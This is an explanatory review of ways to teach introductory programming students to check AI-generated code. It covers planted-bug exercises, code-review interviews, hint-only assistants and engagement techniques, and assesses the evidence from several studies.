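The easiest method is to tell students that the tools make mistakes and show them a few. The professor in Prather and colleagues' 2024 study did this throughout the course, yet Copilot still misled participants P11 and P21. The study had no comparison class, so the demonstrations may have prevented worse problems, but they were clearly not enough to protect every student.

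A general warning can make students more cautious, but it doesn't help them identify which suggestion is wrong. P11 had heard the professor discuss Copilot's wrong answers and still saw no reason to doubt the line `total+=num;`. The content of the warning may also matter. In Skitka's experiment, telling people about the tendency to over-rely on automated aids reduced their errors, but ordering people to verify every instruction did not clearly reduce errors.

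A demonstration is probably more useful if it teaches a quick check. For example, P11's program added the numbers instead of counting how many were positive and how many were negative, a mistake that shows up only with some inputs.

| Input | Program that counts | Program that adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, −1 | More positive (2 against 1) | More positive (9 against 1) |
| 10, −1, −2 | More negative (1 against 2) | More positive (10 against 3) |

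A teacher can ask students to write down two inputs and their correct outputs before looking at any suggestion, and then run the suggested code on both inputs. At least one input should differ from the examples on the exercise sheet. Any list of five numbers would have exposed the error in P21's program, which had only four variables.

This takes a minute or two and doesn't require students to read unfamiliar code. The suggestion is based on what went wrong in those sessions and hasn't been tested. It won't help a student like P4, who misread the exercise and would have written down the wrong answers too.

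### Planted bugs

Pădurean and colleagues gave their CS1 students a reason to inspect the assistant's code by planting small faults in its correct programs. Their system works like this:

1. The student writes a request, and the assistant writes a C program.
2. The platform runs the program on hidden tests.
3. If the program fails, the student gets it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug.
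4. If it passes, the same AI model writes five versions of it, each meant to contain a small, realistic fault.
5. The platform tries these versions and gives the student the first one that compiles but fails a test.
6. If none of the five does, the student gets the correct program.

The student can then edit the code or send another request. Another request rarely finishes the exercise, because the platform usually plants a fault in the next correct program too. According to the published counts, about one correct program in seven reached the student intact, and nearly one in four did on the exercise about counting negative numbers. A student could therefore sometimes succeed by asking repeatedly.

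The exercises were graded homework. Students had a week and needed to solve two of the five, which 98% of them did. The researchers warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully, but the platform didn't show which faults were planted.

### One planted bug, step by step

One exercise asks students to sort part of an array, from position `start` to position `end`. A simple way to do this, called an exchange sort, compares the value at each position `i` with every later value and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. In one planted version, the inner loop starts at the beginning of the segment instead of at `i + 1`. In an exchange sort whose outer loop covers the whole segment, the faulty code looks like this:

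```
for (int i = start; i <= end; i++)
    for (int j = start; j <= end; j++)   // should be j = i + 1
        if (array[i] > array[j])
            swap(array, i, j);
```

The inner loop now also compares each value with earlier ones and undoes some of the sorting. The table shows how the segment 3, 1, 2 changes in both versions.

| Stage | Correct version | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
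| After `i` = first position | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| After `i` = second position | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| After `i` = third position | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

The planted version sorts every segment from largest to smallest. If the outer loop stops one position earlier, as it often does in an exchange sort, 3, 1, 2 comes out unchanged, and the program seems to have done nothing.

A student who sees 3, 2, 1 will probably be tempted to change `>` to `<`. With the outer loop shown above, the program then sorts every segment correctly and passes the tests, although the inner loop still starts in the wrong place. So a successful repair doesn't prove that the student found the fault. To find out, a teacher has to ask the student why the original code failed.

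### What students did with natural and planted bugs

Pădurean and colleagues analysed 6,071 turns in which a student responded to faulty code, about half of them after natural bugs and half after planted ones. The table covers only the first reply in each session.

| | After a natural bug | After a planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Student sent another request first | 52% | 31% |
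| Success after editing | 63% | 92% |
| Success after another request | 43% | 88% |
| Success overall | 51% | 90% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

The overall success rates overstate how well students fixed planted bugs. When a student sent another request, the researchers counted it as a success if the assistant's next program was correct before the platform planted a new fault in it. A student with a planted bug had already written a request that produced a correct program, so the next request was likely to produce one too and count as a success, even though the student still had a broken program on the screen.

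Success after editing is a better measure of the students' own work, because it means the student got the program working without asking the assistant again, though sometimes after several attempts. With the rows combined, students went straight to the code and repaired it in about 62% of cases after a planted bug and 29% after a natural one.

Planted bugs were easier to fix by design, because each was a small change to a working program. Natural bugs often came from a request that described the wrong task, and in those cases it was sensible to rewrite the request. Success rates for planted and natural bugs differed clearly in four of the five exercises, and the fifth had too few planted bugs to compare. But students clearly preferred editing after planted bugs in only two exercises, so the difference in their choices is less certain.

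Still, the planted bugs got many students to work on the code itself, which they may not do otherwise. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Padurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 900 CS1 students who solved problems by writing prompts. When a prompt failed, students focused more on clarifying what they wanted than on tracing the generated code or examining the test cases.

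The experiment with planted bugs mostly tested whether students could fix faulty code, not whether they could detect the faults. The platform showed students the failed tests, so they didn't have to suspect a fault themselves. P21 had no such help before submitting. The experiment also had no comparison group or later test, so it can't show whether students learned to judge code better.

### How to plant bugs without the software

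A teacher can give students much of the same practice by changing one detail of a correct program and checking that the course's tests catch it. Pădurean and colleagues found dozens of faults for each exercise. One made the program return `i + 1` instead of `i`, and another made it count each negative number twice. One of their planted bugs left a counter without a starting value, which is a poor choice because the counter may happen to start at zero on a student's computer, and the program will then work.

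About half of the programs that students are given to check should be correct, as in a judgement test. Nearly every program on the researchers' platform had a fault, so students could learn to distrust everything. The teacher can also hide the test results until the student has written down whether the program is right and why, so that the student practises finding faults.

Students can get around the exercise by pasting the faulty program into another chatbot. Northeastern University's *A Flipped Classroom Approach for Fostering Debugging Skills and AI Literacy* advises teachers to choose an error too complex for the AI tool to solve easily. That is hard in CS1, because a current model can fix almost any error that a beginner could find. A supervised lab without AI is more reliable.

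After the exercise, the teacher should also explain which faults were planted. One student in the study by Pădurean and colleagues already suspected that chatbots give wrong answers on purpose, to make people send more prompts. An exercise with secret faults could easily strengthen that belief.

### A comparison of two years

In *AI-Generated Errors as a Learning Tool* (January 2026), Sakibayev, Sakibayeva and Toybazarov compared two groups of second-year students in a C++ club they ran at Zhetysu University in Kazakhstan. The students already knew some C or C++. One year, 40 students explained and improved code from ChatGPT. The next year, another 40 corrected deliberate errors in ChatGPT's code.

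Each year's club had two subgroups of 20. The subgroups that corrected errors averaged 7.8 and 9.3 out of 10 on the club's exams, compared with 6.2 and 7.3 for the previous year's subgroups. But the later students were examined on correcting faulty code, which they had practised, while the earlier students had to improve or extend working code. The two subgroups that corrected errors also differed from each other by about 1.5 points, nearly as much as the 1.6-point gap between the lower-scoring subgroups of the two years.

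The researchers also compared average scores on ten topics, not individual students' scores, and one reported p-value (0.041) doesn't match its t value of 10.46, which would give a p far below 0.001. A compiler would find many of the planted errors, such as missing semicolons. The study is therefore very weak evidence that correcting AI code improves students' judgement.

### Interviews about submitted code

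Another approach is to let students use AI freely and make them explain what they hand in. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at Utah State University that did this in autumn 2025. Each of the 96 students had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant after every weekly assignment. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade and the program for 30%. Students who missed the interview got zero for both parts.

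The interviewer hides the code at first, which makes it harder for the student to improvise an explanation by reading it. The student summarises the problem, says what made the program difficult to test, and describes the solution in plain English. The interviewer also asks how much the student used AI and whether it helped. They open the code only after this, then match it to the student's written plan and run some test cases.

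In an end-of-course survey, 65% of students agreed that the interviews helped them avoid over-reliance on AI, and 18% disagreed. About 90% said the interviews motivated them to understand their code. The survey recorded students' opinions and did not measure how well they checked their code.

Scores on two supervised exams did not differ significantly from those in 2023 and 2024, when the course banned AI for assignments. The published figures suggest that any drop in scores was probably no more than about three percentage points. That is reassuring for a teacher who wants to lift a ban, but it doesn't show that the interviews improved learning. The course also replaced ordinary lectures with videos and exercises in class, which could have raised or lowered scores.

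Students had probably used AI during the ban too. The researchers logged typing in 2024 and 2025 and counted any insertion of more than two characters, including an accepted inline suggestion, as a paste. Pastes made up 61% of the characters entered in 2024, under the ban, and 68% in 2025, without it. Students pasted larger blocks in 2025, but the time they spent and their number of keystrokes did not clearly change. Fowles and colleagues think that students kept working on the code because they expected an interview. This is plausible, but the log doesn't record students' reasons.

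The main drawback is the staff time required. Interviewing 96 students for 15 minutes each takes 24 hours per assignment, or a little over two hours for each of the 11 assistants. Some interviews ran much longer, and one student reported a session of an hour and 20 minutes. The most common complaint, from 31 of 92 students, was that some assistants asked harder questions or graded more harshly than others. The course has since made scheduling more flexible, and students who miss an interview can still earn up to 30%.

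A student can also prepare by asking a chatbot to explain the program and memorising the answer. The interviewer can make this less useful by changing a line and asking what the program will now do. Showing the student a nearly correct version of their own program would test their ability to check code more directly, since a student can explain working code well and still miss a fault.

### Assistants that withhold the solution

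A course can also provide an assistant that helps without writing the program. *CodeAid* (2024) describes one that answers in ordinary language or pseudo-code, an outline of a program that a computer can't run. When a student submits faulty code, the assistant marks the lines to change and suggests how, but doesn't show the corrected program. *CodeAid* (2024) reports that more than 700 students in a second-year C course could use it for a term. They had already taken courses in Python and Java, so they were not new to programming.

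The assistant mostly worked as its designers intended. In a sample of about 1,750 questions, students asked directly for code in 10%, and the assistant gave a short piece of code that solved the request in only 2%. But when students used the feature for help with writing code, about half of the sampled replies contained the exact solution in pseudo-code.

Students still had to check the assistant's answers, because only 79% of the sampled replies were correct, and only 63% of those from the code-fixing feature. The models were older, so a current version would surely do better. One student trusted the assistant more than Google because it was part of the course, which suggests that a teacher's endorsement can encourage over-trust.

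The easiest workaround was to use another tool. The course banned ChatGPT, but in an anonymous survey of 200 students, 57% said they had used it, including 19% who used only ChatGPT and not the course's assistant. Students liked ChatGPT's longer answers and code examples. Even a small inconvenience can also drive students away. Several avoided the course's assistant because they had to rate each reply before asking another question.

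The study examined how students used the assistant and what they thought of it, but not how much they learned. Newer assistants of this kind may have even less evidence behind them. *Learning, Not Just Coding* (Sapoglu and Mohamed, 2026) presents one that responds to a crashing loop by asking the student to trace the loop variable. Sapoglu and Mohamed tested it only with simulated students, so their results show that it can withhold a solution but not whether real students would keep using it.

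### Making students work before they can use the code

An assistant can instead provide the whole program but make the student do something with it first. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, compared seven ways to do this. In one, students had to put shuffled lines in order. In another, they had to find three or four planted errors. The two that the researchers judged most promising worked as follows:

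- In Lead-and-Reveal, the student answers a question about what the program should do next, and the assistant then shows the matching line.
- In Trace-and-Predict, the student steps through the program and predicts the values of its variables.

The researchers divided 82 students from a data structures course into eight groups, one for each technique and one that got the code and an explanation immediately. After four tasks with AI, everyone wrote two similar programs without it. In a second experiment, 42 students used the ordinary assistant and revised versions of the two chosen techniques, each on a different topic. For this test, they filled in missing lines.

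| | Test score, first experiment | Test score, second experiment | Time on the task, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code shown immediately | 32% | 58% | 8 minutes |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58% | 55% | 14 minutes |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54% | 64% | 21 minutes |

None of the differences in test scores was statistically significant. In the first experiment, students using Lead-and-Reveal scored 27 points higher than those using the ordinary assistant, but with groups of 10 or 11, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 54. In the second experiment, the Lead-and-Reveal group scored lowest. The techniques may help, but these results don't show that they do, and both took students much longer than just reading the code.

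Kazemitabaar and colleagues also report that Lead-and-Reveal made students better at judging their own ability. After students used it, their confidence correlated with their test scores at 0.26, compared with about 0.15 in the other two conditions. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The p-value for the 0.26 also seems to have been calculated as if each student's two test tasks came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

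Students in this study who had to find planted errors rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for those who got the code immediately, although the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Six of the 11 students in the planted-error group said the errors confused them. Pădurean and colleagues planted one error at a time, and about half of their students found the errors easy to locate and fix, so a teacher should probably start with one.

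Students also found ways to avoid thinking. Those in the group with planted errors could keep asking for hints until they got the corrected line, and one student said this meant they "don't need to think". In the first version of Lead-and-Reveal, students could guess from a list of answers. Limiting hints would make it harder to avoid thinking, but could also leave weaker students stuck.

All the code in these experiments was correct apart from the planted errors, so the experiments don't show whether students would reject a wrong program. Students who had used Trace-and-Predict ran the finished code 0.6 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for students who got the code immediately. This was reasonable because the Trace-and-Predict students had already watched the code run on one example, but one example may not be enough when the assistant makes mistakes.

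### A sequence for one course

A teacher could combine these methods over a term of about 12 weeks, starting with the cheapest. The weeks below are only a guide.

| When | What the teacher does | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Demonstrates wrong suggestions and has students write two test inputs before looking at the code | More students choose inputs that expose a fault the teacher has prepared |
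| Week 3 | Gives an unaided test of judging correct and faulty programs | Nothing yet, because this is the starting point |
| Weeks 4–6 | Runs supervised labs with correct programs and planted bugs, and asks for a verdict before showing test results | On a new test, students accept fewer faulty programs without rejecting more correct ones |
| Weeks 7–10 | Interviews students about submitted code | More students can predict the effect of a changed line, and unaided exam scores hold up |
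| Weeks 7–12 | Offers an assistant that gives hints or asks questions before showing code | Students write a new program better without AI, and an anonymous survey shows that they haven't switched to another tool |

A teacher without enough staff for weekly interviews could interview each student once or twice, or pick a few students at random each week. Providing an assistant that withholds code is probably the easiest step to leave out, because students can easily use a different assistant.

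The most direct way to measure checking is to see whether students catch faults that nobody has pointed out. If the course has its own assistant, the teacher can tell students at the start of term that it will occasionally suggest code with a planted bug, and then count how many of these bugs remain in submitted homework. Students shouldn't lose marks for the planted bugs they miss. If they are learning to check, the share they miss should fall over the term on exercises of similar difficulty.

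Students may improve during a term simply because they learn more programming. To separate this from the effect of the labs, the teacher can randomly assign half the class to start the planted bugs in week 4 and the other half to start in week 7, after both halves have taken the second test. In a class of 100, if the share of faulty programs each student accepts has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, the difference between the two halves' average shares would have a margin of error of about 11 points. A teacher could therefore detect a large effect with one class but would need several to detect a modest one.
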